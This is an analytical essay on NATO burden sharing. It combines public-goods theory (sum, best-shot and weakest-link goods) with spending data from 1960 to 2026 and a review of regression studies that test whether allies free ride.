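Suppose three allies make efforts of 10, 3 and 1. If they are filling a common stockpile of shells, the level of protection is the sum, 14. If they are separately trying to break an enemy's code, one success is enough for all of them, so the level depends only on the largest effort, 10. Code-breaking is then a best-shot good. If they are screening air passengers, and a hijacker can board in any of the three countries, safety is a weakest-link good, which depends only on the smallest effort, 1.

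With the stockpile, several allies may contribute, but the largest tends to pay more than its share, for the reasons Olson and Zeckhauser gave.

With code-breaking, the efforts of 3 and 1 add nothing, so those allies will stop and one ally, not necessarily the largest, will pay for everything. Under Big's and Little's original valuations, if Little had already produced 10 units, Big would do better to use those than to pay for 20 of its own. Little's 10 units are worth about 46 to Big and cost it nothing, while 20 units of its own are worth about 60 but cost 20, a net gain of about 40. With valuations of this form, Big is sure to end up paying only if it values security more than about 2.7 times as highly as Little does. America's economy was over six times the size of Germany's in 1964, so the United States was likely to pay for best-shot goods such as code-breaking in NATO.

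If three allies supply 10, 3 and 1 units of passenger screening, the first two are wasting most of their effort and will cut back to 1. All three then pay the same amount, which takes a larger share of a small country's income. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained that the ally that wants least sets the level. If Big is willing to supply up to 20 units and Little only up to 10, each supplies 10. Big gets two-thirds of the benefit and pays half of the cost, the opposite of Olson's "exploitation".

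Big then has a reason to help Little pay. At 10 units, one more unit from each country costs 2 in total and is worth 2 to Big and 1 to Little. The best level for the pair is 15. A large ally that buys scanners for a small ally's airports is buying security where another unit does the most good, though the purchase may look generous.

Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods are less underprovided than goods supplied by the sum of contributions, and that best-shot goods are more underprovided. If two equal allies each value security at 15 ln G, they supply 15 units in total when their contributions are summed, though 30 would be best. With a weakest link, each supplies 15, which is the best level, because neither can leave the job to the other. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their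 part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had laboratory participants contribute in turn, and the results strongly confirmed that free riding is lowest for weakest links and highest for best shots.

Much of defence lies between a sum of allies' efforts and a weakest link. Hirshleifer suggested ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the larger ones less weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, efforts of 1, 3 and 10 produce a protection level of 5. A border with mobile reserves might work like this, because a strong ally can partly make up for a badly guarded stretch. Flexible response moved NATO in this direction, since a member that neglected its conventional forces became a weak link.

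### When can an ally be shut out?

Some protection is a club good, so its supplier can refuse it to allies that don't pay. For example, the inventor of a better missile can share the design with only some allies.

The same programme can be a public good or a private one, depending on its design. In the 1980s the United States pursued the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Sandler and Hartley note that a complete shield over America and its allies would have removed any incentive for the Europeans to contribute. A limited system that guarded only American missile bases would have given them an incentive, because Europeans who wanted cover for their own cities would have had to help pay for it.

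Denying an ally protection is much harder when its fall would help the common enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a country loses when an ally falls, because the enemy grows stronger, whereas a firm gains when a competitor goes bankrupt. By signing a treaty, the large members also lose their strongest bargaining weapon, the threat not to defend a small member that refuses to pay. Some countries are protected even without a treaty. Ireland never joined NATO, but a Soviet army would have had to get past several NATO members to reach it.

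A threat to expel an ally is believable when expulsion would save the hegemon more than it would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defending Little adds 3 a year to Big's costs, and that Little's fall would cost Big 50. If losing Big's protection raises Little's chance of falling in any year by 10 percentage points, expulsion saves Big 3 a year and costs it 5 on average, so Little can ignore the threat. If the chance rises by only 4 points, expulsion saves 3 and costs 2, so Little should take the threat seriously. The amount Little fails to pay doesn't affect the calculation. If protecting Little adds nothing to Big's costs, as with a perfectly non-rival deterrent, expulsion saves nothing. Thinning therefore makes the threat more believable, because Big can then save money by expelling Little.

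Nuclear protection is especially hard to withdraw from a neighbour. The United States could hardly ignore a nuclear attack on Canada, because fallout would drift across the border. Stationing American troops and their families in West Germany, Britain and Italy also made protection hard to withdraw, because an attack on those countries would have killed Americans. This helps to explain why, as Sandler and Murdoch report, Europeans who had complained about hosting American troops at first opposed their withdrawal after the cold war.

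An alliance can reduce a member's protection without expelling it. The North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to help an attacked ally, but each member decides what help is necessary, and that help need not include force. Allies also have reason to doubt a promise that would be disastrous to keep. Mark Harrison cites Avery Goldstein's argument that Britain and France would not have paid for their own nuclear weapons if they had fully trusted the American guarantee. Covering more allies doesn't weaken nuclear deterrence, but deterrence is a pure public good only to the extent that allies and enemies believe in it.

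The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of protection. The entries for sea lanes and intelligence are inferred from the definitions rather than tested. A patrol that drives pirates out of a strait helps every ship that passes, whereas an escorted convoy can exclude ships from countries that don't pay. Intelligence combines two rules, because one agency's success can serve everyone, but a shared secret is only as safe as the least careful member keeps it.

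| Protection | Does it thin? | Can the supplier exclude an ally? | How do contributions combine? | Predicted free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | No | Hardly, if an attack on the ally would also harm the supplier | Close to best shot | High, but lower if allies doubt the promise |
| Border defence | Yes | Partly, by stationing troops elsewhere | Between sum and weakest link | Low on the exposed border, high behind it |
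| Sea-lane patrol | Yes, over a larger area of sea | Not on an open route, but easily with convoys | Roughly a sum | High on open routes, low with convoys |
| Intelligence sharing | No | Yes | Best shot for discovery, weakest link for secrecy | Low if the supplier demands something in return, otherwise high |
| Missile defence | Yes, once interceptors run short | Yes for separate sites, hardly for a shield over a whole region | Roughly a sum | Low for separate sites, high for a regional shield |

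## What do NATO's spending figures show?

NATO supplies nearly all of these kinds of protection but reports their cost as a single figure for each country, so we can't use the figures to work out who paid for deterrence and who paid for border guards. They do show whether the largest member's share of total spending exceeds its share of total income, and how that has changed over time.

### The American share from 1960 to 2026

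| Year | US share of members' income | US share of members' military spending | Ratio | US defence burden as a multiple of the other members' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 63% | 74% | about 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2014 | 50% | 73% | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| 2021 | 52% | 70% | 1.35 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 52% | 59% | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 52% | 57% | 1.11 | 1.3 |

The first row uses Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for fourteen members. The rows for 2014 to 2025 are based on NATO's annual report, which uses 2021 prices and exchange rates for every year. The last row combines the July 2026 totals from ICDS with an American burden of 3.17%, taken from *Estimări NATO* (2026) by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

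The last column shows the gap more clearly than the ratio does. The United States earns about half of the members' income, so its ratio could not exceed about 2 even if it paid for everything, and 1.45 is therefore very high. In 2014, two decades after the cold war, the United States spent 3.71% of its GDP on defence, 2.7 times the 1.40% that the other members together spent. The multiple was only about 1.7 in 1960, at the height of the cold war, when Olson and Zeckhauser's puzzle began.

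The share did not rise steadily in between. The United States accounted for 55.1% of the members' military spending in 1980, its lowest share in the table. Exchange rates alone can move these shares by a few percentage points, so differences of that size deserve little weight. At 2014 exchange rates, rather than those of 2021, the United States had 46% of the members' income and 69% of their military spending in 2014, a ratio of 1.50.

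Since 2014 the gap has narrowed quickly, mostly because the other allies spent more. The multiple would have fallen from 2.7 to 1.6 between 2014 and 2025 if only their burden had changed, and to 2.3 if only the American burden had changed. American spending grew by 12% in real terms over the period, but the American economy grew by 30%, so the American burden shrank to 3.19%.

By NATO's figures, real spending by the European allies and Canada rose 106% between 2014 and 2025. That slightly overstates the change, because the total includes Montenegro, North Macedonia, Finland and Sweden only from the year each joined. For the 26 allies that were members with armed forces throughout, the increase was 97%. Most of the increase came after 2022. Spending by the European allies and Canada rose only from 1.40% to 1.62% of GDP between 2014 and 2022, but reached 2.33% by 2025.

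The European allies and Canada raised their share of the alliance's spending from 30.3% in 2021 to 40.7% in 2025, and ICDS expects 42.7% in 2026. The shift is slowing, as the gain expected for 2026 is less than half the previous year's. If past trends continue, ICDS finds that these allies could outspend the United States by the end of the decade. The American excess would disappear slightly earlier, when the American share of spending falls to about 52%, the same as its share of income.

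In 2021 prices, the United States spent about $230 billion more than its proportionate share in 2014 and about $110 billion more in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 imply an excess of roughly $80 billion. The complaint that the hegemon pays more than its share was therefore most accurate about a decade ago. These figures also fit poorly with the complaint that its costs keep rising, at least relative to income, because the American burden has fallen from 9.0% in 1964 to about a third of that now.

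### Size or distance from Russia?

Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of .49 between economic size and defence burden for 1964. By the late 1990s, the correlation was close to zero. Todd Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014) continued the tests and found almost no exploitation of the rich from 1999 to 2009, but saw the first sign of it in 2010.

For later years, the same calculation with the annual report's country tables gives a coefficient of .29 for 2014 (with 27 members), .05 for 2021 and −.01 for 2025. For 2026, ICDS gives exact burdens for the five highest spenders, places Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the United States next, and puts Slovenia last. If we treat those four as equal to each other, and likewise the 21 allies between 2% and 3%, the coefficient is about −.05. None of these coefficients is statistically distinguishable from zero.

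In 2021, the rank correlation was about zero although the American burden was more than twice that of the other members. This is possible because the United States counts as only one of 29 countries in a ranking, and the next largest members spent little on defence relative to GDP. Germany, the second-largest economy, spent 1.43% of GDP, Canada 1.26% and Spain 1.02%, while tiny Montenegro spent 1.56%. The coefficient is therefore very weak evidence of whether the largest member pays too much.

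If size itself raised a country's burden, Germany and Canada should have spent a larger share of GDP on defense than Portugal and Croatia, but in 2014 they spent a smaller one. The United States spent a far larger share than any other member that year, which might reflect its size but might equally reflect its commitments outside Europe or its wish to lead.

Distance from Russia predicts spending much better than a country's size does, but only in recent years. The table gives unweighted averages, so Estonia counts as much as Poland. It includes Finland, Sweden and the two small Balkan states even for the years before they joined NATO.

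| Average defence burden | 2014 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six allies that border Russia or Belarus (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland) | 1.44% | 1.90% | 3.59% |
| The 24 other allies in Europe and Canada | 1.25% | 1.54% | 2.22% |
| United States | 3.71% | 3.47% | 3.19% |

In 2014, bordering Russia or Belarus made hardly any difference to an ally's defense burden. Latvia and Lithuania, which both border Russia, spent less than 1% of GDP. By 2025, the gap between allies with such a border and those without was almost 1.4 percentage points. Having a border with Russia or Belarus accounted for only about 3% of the variance in burdens among these thirty allies in 2014, but about 70% in 2025. Size and burden were almost unrelated among the same allies in 2025 (rank correlation −.07).

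The forecasts for 2026 continue the pattern. Lithuania has the highest burden at 5.33%, followed by Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%. Greece comes fifth at 3.65%, which its rivalry with Turkey explains better than fear of Russia does. The United States, at 3.17%, ranks between sixth and ninth. According to Mediafax, the figure is 2.69% for Germany, 2.56% for Britain and 2.22% for France.

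Distance alone can't explain the change, because the borders did not move between 2014 and 2025. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the obvious reason the same border came to matter more. Distance also doesn't predict every country's spending well. Hungary and Slovakia border Ukraine, yet each spent about 2.1% of GDP in 2025, while Denmark, which is farther from the fighting, spent 3.34%. Governments evidently differ in how much Russia worries them.

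Without the six border states, the rank correlation between size and spending among the remaining 25 members, including the United States, is .20 for 2025. Olson and Zeckhauser would expect a positive correlation, but with 25 countries, one this small could easily be chance.

Distance provides a measure, independent of spending, of how much an ally values defence. The tests of the 1960s had no such measure. The pattern fits both Olson and Zeckhauser's model and the joint product model, but it would look the same if the border states wanted more defence and no ally was free riding. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence on how each ally responds when the others change their spending.

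### What the allies promised

NATO's defence ministers first agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence. Heads of government committed to it at their Wales summit in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They also committed to a second guideline of spending at least 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment and related research. At Vilnius in 2023, they made 2% a minimum.

At The Hague in 2025, NATO allies set a new spending target of 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, under the same definition of defence spending as before, and up to 1.5% is for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians and building up the arms industry. Each ally must submit an annual plan showing a credible path to the 3.5%, and NATO will review the balance of spending in 2029. CSIS reports that Spain obtained an exemption, and The National's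 *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) reports that Spain has ruled out going above 2.1%.

For years, few members met the 2% guideline. According to CSIS, three of 27 members met it in 2014 (the United States, Greece and Britain) and seven of 29 did in 2022. For 2026, NATO expects 17 allies to meet the 1.5% guideline and five, not including the United States, to meet the 3.5% one.

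Setting the same percentage target for every member means that members should pay in proportion to income. If the European allies and Canada all reached 3.5% while the United States stayed at 3.17%, the United States would have about 52% of the allies' income but pay about 49% of the total. Researchers would then have to explain why the largest ally paid less than its proportional share.

Unlike marginal cost sharing, the Hague target leaves each country paying the whole cost of any forces it adds. If Belgium adds a battalion, most of the added security still goes to its allies, so its reason to underspend is as strong as before. The target works only to the extent that governments mind missing it or fear what the United States might do.

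### How three allies fell back below 2%

NATO's figures from August 2025 showed all its members reaching 2% of GDP that year, as Reuters' *All NATO members hit old spending target, only three meet new goal* (2025) reported. NATO's annual report of March 2026 still put all 31 members with armed forces at 2% or more, but its July 2026 update put three of them below 2%.

| | March 2026 estimate for 2025 | July 2026 revision |
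|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 2.01% | 1.86% |
| Slovenia | 2.04% | 1.57% |
| Albania | 2.00% | 1.48% |

ICDS explains that the earlier figures were based on planned spending and the later ones on official data about actual spending. The National reported that NATO had asked all three countries to resubmit parts of their data.

The three countries together missed the target by $800 million. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called this marginal next to the $571 billion that the European allies and Canada spent, according to the Slovak news site Topky.sk (*Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky*, 2026). The sum is marginal, but the revision is more interesting as evidence of how much to trust the figures of countries that only just meet the target.

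The German broadcaster DW counted ten allies that spent between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP on defence in NATO's March figures, and five of them (Albania, Belgium, Canada, Portugal and Spain) reported exactly 2.00%. Ten countries with such different armies and neighbours probably would not have arrived at such similar figures without a target. Some clearly raised their budgets to reach it. Belgium reported a real increase of 58% in one year, Spain 45% and Canada 41%. But a government can also reach 2% by counting more of its existing spending as defence.

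The clearest case is Italy, whose reported burden rose from 1.52% to 2.01% of GDP in 2025. Martinelli (2026) argues in *How much (and how) NATO spends on defense* that most of this rise came from reclassifying items already in the state budget, including some pensions, space projects, cybersecurity and parts of the police and coast guard. He estimates that such reclassification, including an earlier round in 2020, accounts for about €15 billion of the €47 billion Italy now reports for 2025. Without it, Italy's burden would be about 1.4%. This is one analyst's estimate, and some of the items may well belong under NATO's definition, which includes police forces that have military training and could deploy abroad. His account is consistent with NATO's count of Italian military personnel, which rose from 173,400 to 193,700 in the same year.

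Czechia had a similar argument about roads and railways. Its government budgeted about 185 billion koruna for defence in 2026, or 2.07% of GDP. Of that sum, 30 billion was to come from outside the defence ministry, mainly for transport infrastructure. Lidovky.cz's *Výdaje na obranu budou prioritou, vzkázal šéf NATO. Česku hrozí propad* (2026) reported that experts doubted NATO would accept this part and put military spending proper at about 1.73% of GDP. In its July forecast, NATO nevertheless put both Czechia and Albania just above 2% for 2026.

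Both had raised their spending under heavy pressure before the Ankara summit, and Albania had risked losing its turn to host the next one, according to the Dutch news agency ANP's *NAVO* (2026). NATO expects only Slovenia, at 1.61%, to miss the old target in 2026. ANP adds that Slovenia's new government intends to spend more but took office too late for the forecast to include its plans.

Martinelli expects the 1.5% for related spending to encourage more creative accounting because its boundaries are looser, which seems likely. But creative accounting distorts the comparison between the United States and the rest of NATO much less. If we remove all €15 billion from Italy's figure, the American share of NATO spending in 2025 rises by little more than half a percentage point.

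### How much of the American budget is for NATO?

A much larger uncertainty is how much of the American spending in NATO's figures goes on guarding the American homeland and allies in Asia.

In 2025 the United States paid more than its proportionate share of the alliance's defense only if more than 73% of its military spending served the alliance. The European allies and Canada spent $574 billion that year, in 2021 prices. At the same rate relative to its income, the United States would have contributed $610 billion, which is 73% of the $838 billion it actually spent on its military.

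The same calculation gives 38% for 2014, 47% for 2021 and about 80% for 2026. In 2014, the United States was overpaying even if only half of its military effort served NATO. On the same assumption, in 2025 it would have paid 42% of the cost with 52% of the income. Because European and Canadian spending has risen, the claim that the United States overpays has gone from fairly safe to dependent on how much of the American military budget we count as serving NATO.

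There is no neutral way to divide American military spending between the defense of the United States and the defense of Europe. An American submarine with nuclear missiles deters attacks on both Seattle and Tallinn. We could charge Europe only for what the United States would save by leaving the alliance, which for the submarine might be nothing, or for what Europe would have to pay for a replacement, which would be a great deal. Counting only the American troops stationed in Europe is close to the first method and leaves out both the nuclear arsenal and the reinforcements that would cross the Atlantic in a war.

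The break-even fractions are also accurate only if all of the other allies' spending is for NATO, and some of it isn't. France and Britain, for example, have forces overseas. If a tenth of the other allies' spending served purposes of their own, the fraction for 2025 would fall from 73% to about 66%.

### Prices, soldiers and aid to Ukraine

NATO converts every budget into dollars at market exchange rates, but a dollar buys more in some countries than in others, especially when spent on personnel. In 2025 the United States spent about $207,000 on personnel for each member of its armed forces, and Turkey about $40,000. These figures include pensions and civilian staff, so they are only a rough guide to differences in pay. Turkey provided 11% of NATO's military personnel and 2% of the alliance's spending.

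Correcting for prices would make the American share of spending look smaller, but it would not necessarily make the United States look less generous, because it would also raise the other members' incomes. Suppose a dollar bought 50% more everywhere outside the United States. The American share of spending in 2025 would drop from 60% to 50% and its share of income from 52% to 42%, so the ratio of the two would rise slightly, from 1.15 to 1.19. A country's defence burden would not change, because it is a percentage of its own GDP. The correction should probably be smaller for defence than for the economy as a whole, since Poland pays less than the United States for a soldier but not for an imported fighter jet.

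The United States provides a much smaller share of NATO's troops than of the alliance's military spending. It had about 1.29 million military personnel in 2025, or 39% of the alliance's total, which is slightly more than its share of the population, about 35%.

The 26 allies whose combined spending rose by 97% had only about 4% more personnel in 2025 than in 2014. Poland added 154,000, but Turkey cut 56,000 and Britain 43,000. More of the money has gone on equipment, which rose from 13% of the average member's defence spending in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025, according to CSIS. The personnel counts exclude trained reserves, so they may understate what countries such as Finland could field. Where a state conscripts its soldiers and pays them little, the conscripts bear part of the army's cost, and that part does not appear in the state's budget.

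The ranking changes again when spending is measured per head. *NATO defense spending tracker*, by Taylor, Salabert and Schneider, reports that Norway has overtaken the United States on this measure, the first European ally on record to do so. Norwegians spent about $3,000 each in 2025 and Americans about $2,500, in 2021 prices. Per-head figures favour rich countries, however. Latvia spent a larger share of its income on defence than Norway did, but only about $800 a head.

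Military aid to Ukraine is mostly missing from all these measures. NATO lets its members count contributions to its own approved trust funds, but not weapons or money given directly to a partner country. An ally therefore gets credit towards its target for shells it buys for its own stores, but not for the same shells bought for Ukraine. Yet the shells bought for Ukraine may do more for the alliance, because every member is safer if the Russian army is weaker.

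Allies have also changed how they pay for this aid. Since August 2025 they have been contributing to the Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List, a scheme through which allies and partner countries buy American weapons for Ukraine. More than two-thirds of NATO's members had contributed by the end of the year. Because the other contributors pay for weapons that the United States supplies, counting the weapons by country of origin would wrongly attribute their cost to the United States.

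None of these accounts includes casualties in an ally's contribution. An ally that sends one battalion to the most dangerous province of a joint war may sacrifice more than an ally that keeps ten battalions at home, but it will still rank lower in a comparison of budgets.

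## Do allies spend less because others spend more?

Spain's low defence burden in 2021 might mean that Spain was relying on its allies' forces, or only that its government saw little to fear. Davidson (2023) argued in *No ‘free-riding’ here* that an ally spending 1% of GDP isn't free riding if it doesn't see Russia as a threat to its territory. Lanoszka complained in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?* that the meaning of the charge is unclear. When its allies spend more, a free rider cuts its own defence budget, or raises it by less than it otherwise would, whereas a country that merely feels safe has no particular reason to react.

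### The spatial-lag regression

Economists usually measure this reaction with a spatial-lag regression. "Lag" here refers to other places, not earlier years. In its simplest form the equation is:

own spending = ρ × (weighted sum of allies' spending) + effects of income, population and threat + a constant for each country + error

The key coefficient, ρ (rho), measures how a country's spending responds to its allies' spending, given its income, population and threats. If ρ is negative, the country spends less when its allies spend more, which is consistent with free riding. If it is zero, the country doesn't respond to its allies' budgets. If it is positive, countries raise and cut their spending together, as in an arms race.

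The weighted sum represents spill-in, and researchers have to decide how much weight to give each ally's spending. The table shows four common rules for choosing the weights, with Belgium as the country whose spending we want to explain.

| Weighting rule | Luxembourg | Poland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contiguity (shared border) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contiguity plus US power projection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
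| Inverse distance between capitals, in hundreds of km | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Weights based on alliance membership suit nuclear deterrence, while weights based on contiguity or distance suit conventional forces. The power projection rule also counts the United States as a neighbour of every country, because American forces can reach them all.

The Belgian and Dutch budgets may affect each other, and an ordinary regression would mix up the two effects. Researchers therefore either estimate all the reactions jointly or use the generalised method of moments (GMM). GMM typically predicts allies' spending from things that shouldn't affect Belgium's budget directly, such as the allies' own incomes.

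### What the NATO regressions found

George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, used the generalized method of moments for the whole period and for two shorter ones starting in 1991 and 1999. They found free riding in all three, whether they weighted allies by distance or by contiguity plus American spending. The results closely matched those from the standard model, which does not weight allies by location. Either location matters less than the joint product model suggests, or the data are too coarse to distinguish the weighting rules.

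An ally might argue that it also contributes through foreign aid and UN peacekeeping. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, added both to military spending and still found that allies cut their combined security spending when the others raised theirs. The result held whether they weighted the other allies' spending by membership, contiguity or distance.

George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, split military spending from 1991 to 2022 into four categories. Free riding was greatest in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, personnel, and infrastructure. One ally's infrastructure spending can rarely replace another's. Greece may well benefit from Dutch fighter jets, for example, but a Dutch air base is little use to a Greek squadron.

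That ordering fits the theory, but it would also appear if governments that wanted to save money for any reason postponed buying jets because they couldn't easily dismiss soldiers. George and Sandler found that free riding in equipment fell after 2014, but NATO's 20% guideline for equipment dates from the same year. The fall may reflect the guideline as much as any change in how allies responded to each other.

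Studies that look beyond NATO often find that countries spend more when others spend more. *Alliances as Contiguity in Spatial Models of Military Expenditures*, for example, reports that a country's military spending rises with that of its geographic neighbours. This is partly because neighbours include enemies, whose spending a country has reason to match.

### Budgets have momentum

If a negative coefficient is statistically significant, the reaction probably isn't zero, but it may still be too small to matter. *Free Riding Reconsidered* (2023), a preprint, criticised the earlier NATO research for never quantifying the effect, and for ignoring how heavily each year's military budget depends on the previous year's, since soldiers have contracts and shipyards have orders.

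The finished version, *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis 2024), covers 27 allies up to 2021. It weights allies by inverse distance and compares models with and without each country's own spending in the previous year. The effects below are the percentage changes in an average member's spending in response to a 1% upward shock to the spending of all its allies.

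| Years | Same-year effect, ignoring last year's spending | Same-year effect, including it | Coefficient on last year's spending | Long-run effect of a permanent shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–2021 | −0.046% | −0.016% | 0.83 | −0.51% |
| 1991–2021 | −0.059% | −0.020% | 0.79 | −0.42% |
| 1999–2021 | −0.084% | −0.029% | 0.76 | −0.48% |

When the model includes the previous year's spending, the immediate effect is about two-thirds smaller, but it then builds up. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimate a cumulative fall of 0.21% to 0.31% after 15 years of a permanent shock, depending on the period.

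The long-run fall of 0.51% in a country's budget is a response to a rise of about 5.4% in its allies' budgets. The allies' budgets get a push of 1% every year, and part of each year's rise carries over into the next. With a coefficient of 0.83, an ally's spending rises by 1% in the first year, by 1.83% in the second and eventually by 1/(1 − 0.83), or nearly 6%. Allies' reactions to each other reduce that to about 5.4%. The estimates therefore don't mean that a country cuts its budget by a quarter or a half of 1% whenever its allies raise theirs by 1%.

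Working through the three periods this way gives a long-run cut of 0.09% to 0.13% for each 1% that allied spending actually rises. That is one and a half to two times what the models without momentum imply, so Kuokštytė and Kuokštis are right that those models miss part of the effect. The cut is still much smaller than the pure public good model predicts. In the earlier example with income effects, Little would cut its defence spending by about 2.6% if Big raised its own by 1%.

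### Reactions to the two superpowers

In *Free-riding in alliances*, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer studied the growth of military spending rather than its level, because a country's overseas interests, history and use of conscription affect growth less. For twelve allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how each country's military spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when it outpaced American growth.

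An ally counted as a free rider if its responses to American spending growth and to faster Soviet spending growth added up to less than 1. It could reach 1 by fully matching either one or through some mixture of the two. Only Portugal, a dictatorship for most of the period, did so, with a sum of 1.12. West Germany scored 0.63, Norway 0.51 and Denmark 0.37. The Netherlands, Belgium, Canada, Turkey, France and Britain all scored about zero or below.

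This standard is demanding, because an ally that kept its budget steady whatever the superpowers did would score zero and count as a free rider, even if it already spent a lot or had little to fear. A narrower test is whether allies slowed their spending when American spending accelerated. Four of the twelve did so at the 5% significance level: the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey. Canada and Portugal showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. Plümper and Neumayer also describe earlier work by Palmer, who found that allies raised their defence burdens when the United States raised its own, but by less than one for one. Whether that is free riding depends on whether the allies had reason to match the American increase in full.

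The scores had almost no correlation with economic size (0.10), which counts against Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, since it implies that smaller allies should free ride more. With Portugal excluded, allies on or near the border of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, free rode noticeably less (a correlation of −0.72). But those countries also had the most to fear from Soviet rearmament, so they may have armed simply because they felt threatened.

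Josh Alley tested the link with size on a much wider sample, 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, and found little sign that members with a small share of an alliance's GDP free ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), the University of Virginia group where he was a researcher, suggests that security within an alliance may not be much of a public good, or that allies may bargain over who pays. Alley's result makes it harder to treat the heavy American burden as an example of a general rule that the largest member bears a disproportionate share, but it doesn't rule out free riding in NATO, which has an unusually dominant member.

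### What happened after Crimea

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 offers a rare chance to see how allies react when some of them suddenly want more defence. If protection is shared, the most exposed allies should spend more and the others should cut back in response.

Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, compared each NATO member with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen so that its spending resembled the member's before the event. Members with a land border with Russia or Ukraine raised their military spending more than their controls did, as the theory predicts. But members without such a border did not cut theirs.

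This is some of the best evidence against strong free riding, because the border states had an obvious reason to spend more other than the budgets of Belgium or Spain. It doesn't rule out weak free riding. Russia's annexation of Crimea also alarmed the other members, and the 2% commitment came in the same year. Those members might have raised their budgets further if Poland and the Baltic states had not raised theirs.

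Vo and Tran (2025), in *Has the Free‐Rider Problem Been Improved in NATO?*, estimated how the links between members' military spending changed over time. They concluded that free riding fell markedly after 1975 and again after March 2014. They attributed the first fall to flexible response, though other studies date its effect differently. Their method measures connectedness, usually defined as the share of unexpected changes in one country's spending that can be traced to changes in others'. This share doesn't show whether countries' spending moved in the same direction or in opposite directions, so weaker links could mean that allies were free riding less or that they were following each other less.

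### Can a regression separate free riding from fear?

When a threat grows, nearly every ally spends more at once. In a regression with a poor measure of the threat, this looks like allies following each other, which pushes the coefficient upwards and hides free riding. Those who believe the negative estimates can therefore argue that the true effect is probably more negative than estimated.

The same problem weakens some of the evidence against free riding. Davidson pointed out that sixteen members raised their military spending in dollars in 2022, although the United States had just repeated its promise to defend them and sent another 20,000 troops to Europe. He thought this contradicted the free-riding critique. But Russia had also just invaded Ukraine, and fear of Russia could easily have outweighed a real temptation to leave defense to the Americans.

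Other shared events can make allies appear to free ride when they are not. American spending rose after 2001 because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, while many European governments saw little danger at home. American and European budgets would have diverged even if European governments had ignored American spending.

Researchers often control for shared events by giving every year its own constant. This fails with membership weights, where each ally's spill-in is the alliance's total spending minus its own. The total is the same for every ally in a given year, so the yearly constants absorb it, leaving only the ally's own spending with a minus sign. The regression would then show perfect free riding even if the allies ignored each other. Distance weights avoid this problem, but only by assuming that protection fades with distance, which is a poor assumption for nuclear deterrence.

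Kuokštytė and Kuokštis instead included smooth time trends and allowed for unexplained similarities between nearby countries. A smooth trend can capture the slow decline in military budgets after the cold war, but not a sudden jump like the one after Russia annexed Crimea.

Measuring the threat directly has not worked well either. George and Sandler (2024) found little evidence that NATO members spent more when Russia did, although those nearest to Russia raised some kinds of spending after 2014. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis added Russian spending and each ally's distance from Russia to their models, and neither the spending nor its interaction with distance had a significant effect. Border states have armed heavily in recent years, so Russia's budget is probably a bad measure of how dangerous Russia seems. If so, controlling for it leaves most of the problem in place.

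In a simple sum of dollars, the United States supplied about 65% of Germany's spill-in in 2025. A regression on that sum is therefore largely a regression on the American budget, including its swings from wars outside Europe. To address this, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis dropped the United States, and the coefficient hardly changed, so American budgets alone are unlikely to produce the result. But this test also excludes the ally on whom the others are supposed to be free riding.

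The main model gives the United States very little weight. It uses logarithms of spending, so an ally's influence depends on the percentage change in its budget and the distance to its capital, not on how many dollars it spends. A 1% rise in Luxembourg's budget affects Belgium about 33 times as much as a 1% rise in America's. That is a poor measure of Belgium's protection, so the estimate is best understood as a reaction to neighbours' spending. However, a version that treats the United States as every member's closest ally gave a similar coefficient.

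A country that spends less because its allies spend more may not be free riding. *Free riding, network effects, and burden sharing in defense cooperation networks* reports that countries with more defence cooperation spend less on defence, but attributes this more to efficiency than to free riding. If Belgium and the Netherlands train their sailors together, both can spend less without either free riding on the other.

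### How large is the effect in money?

Suppose that every NATO member except Germany permanently raised its 2025 defence budget by 10%, or about $150 billion in total. If Germany reacted like the average member in Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's models, it would eventually spend about 1% less than otherwise, a cut of $1.2 billion from $121 billion. That is less than one cent for each extra dollar its allies spent, compared with 90 cents in the earlier example with income effects.

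Plümper and Neumayer's estimates are more useful for a rise in American spending alone, because they measure the reaction to the United States separately. Their twelve coefficients average about −0.06, so a 10% rise in American spending would lower the other allies' budgets by about 0.6%. At 2025 levels, the United States would spend an extra $98 billion and the others would cut about $4 billion. The averages from their alternative models range from slightly above zero to −0.17, which implies anything from a small increase to a cut of about $11 billion. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's model with the United States as everyone's closest ally implies a cut of only about $200 million for Germany.

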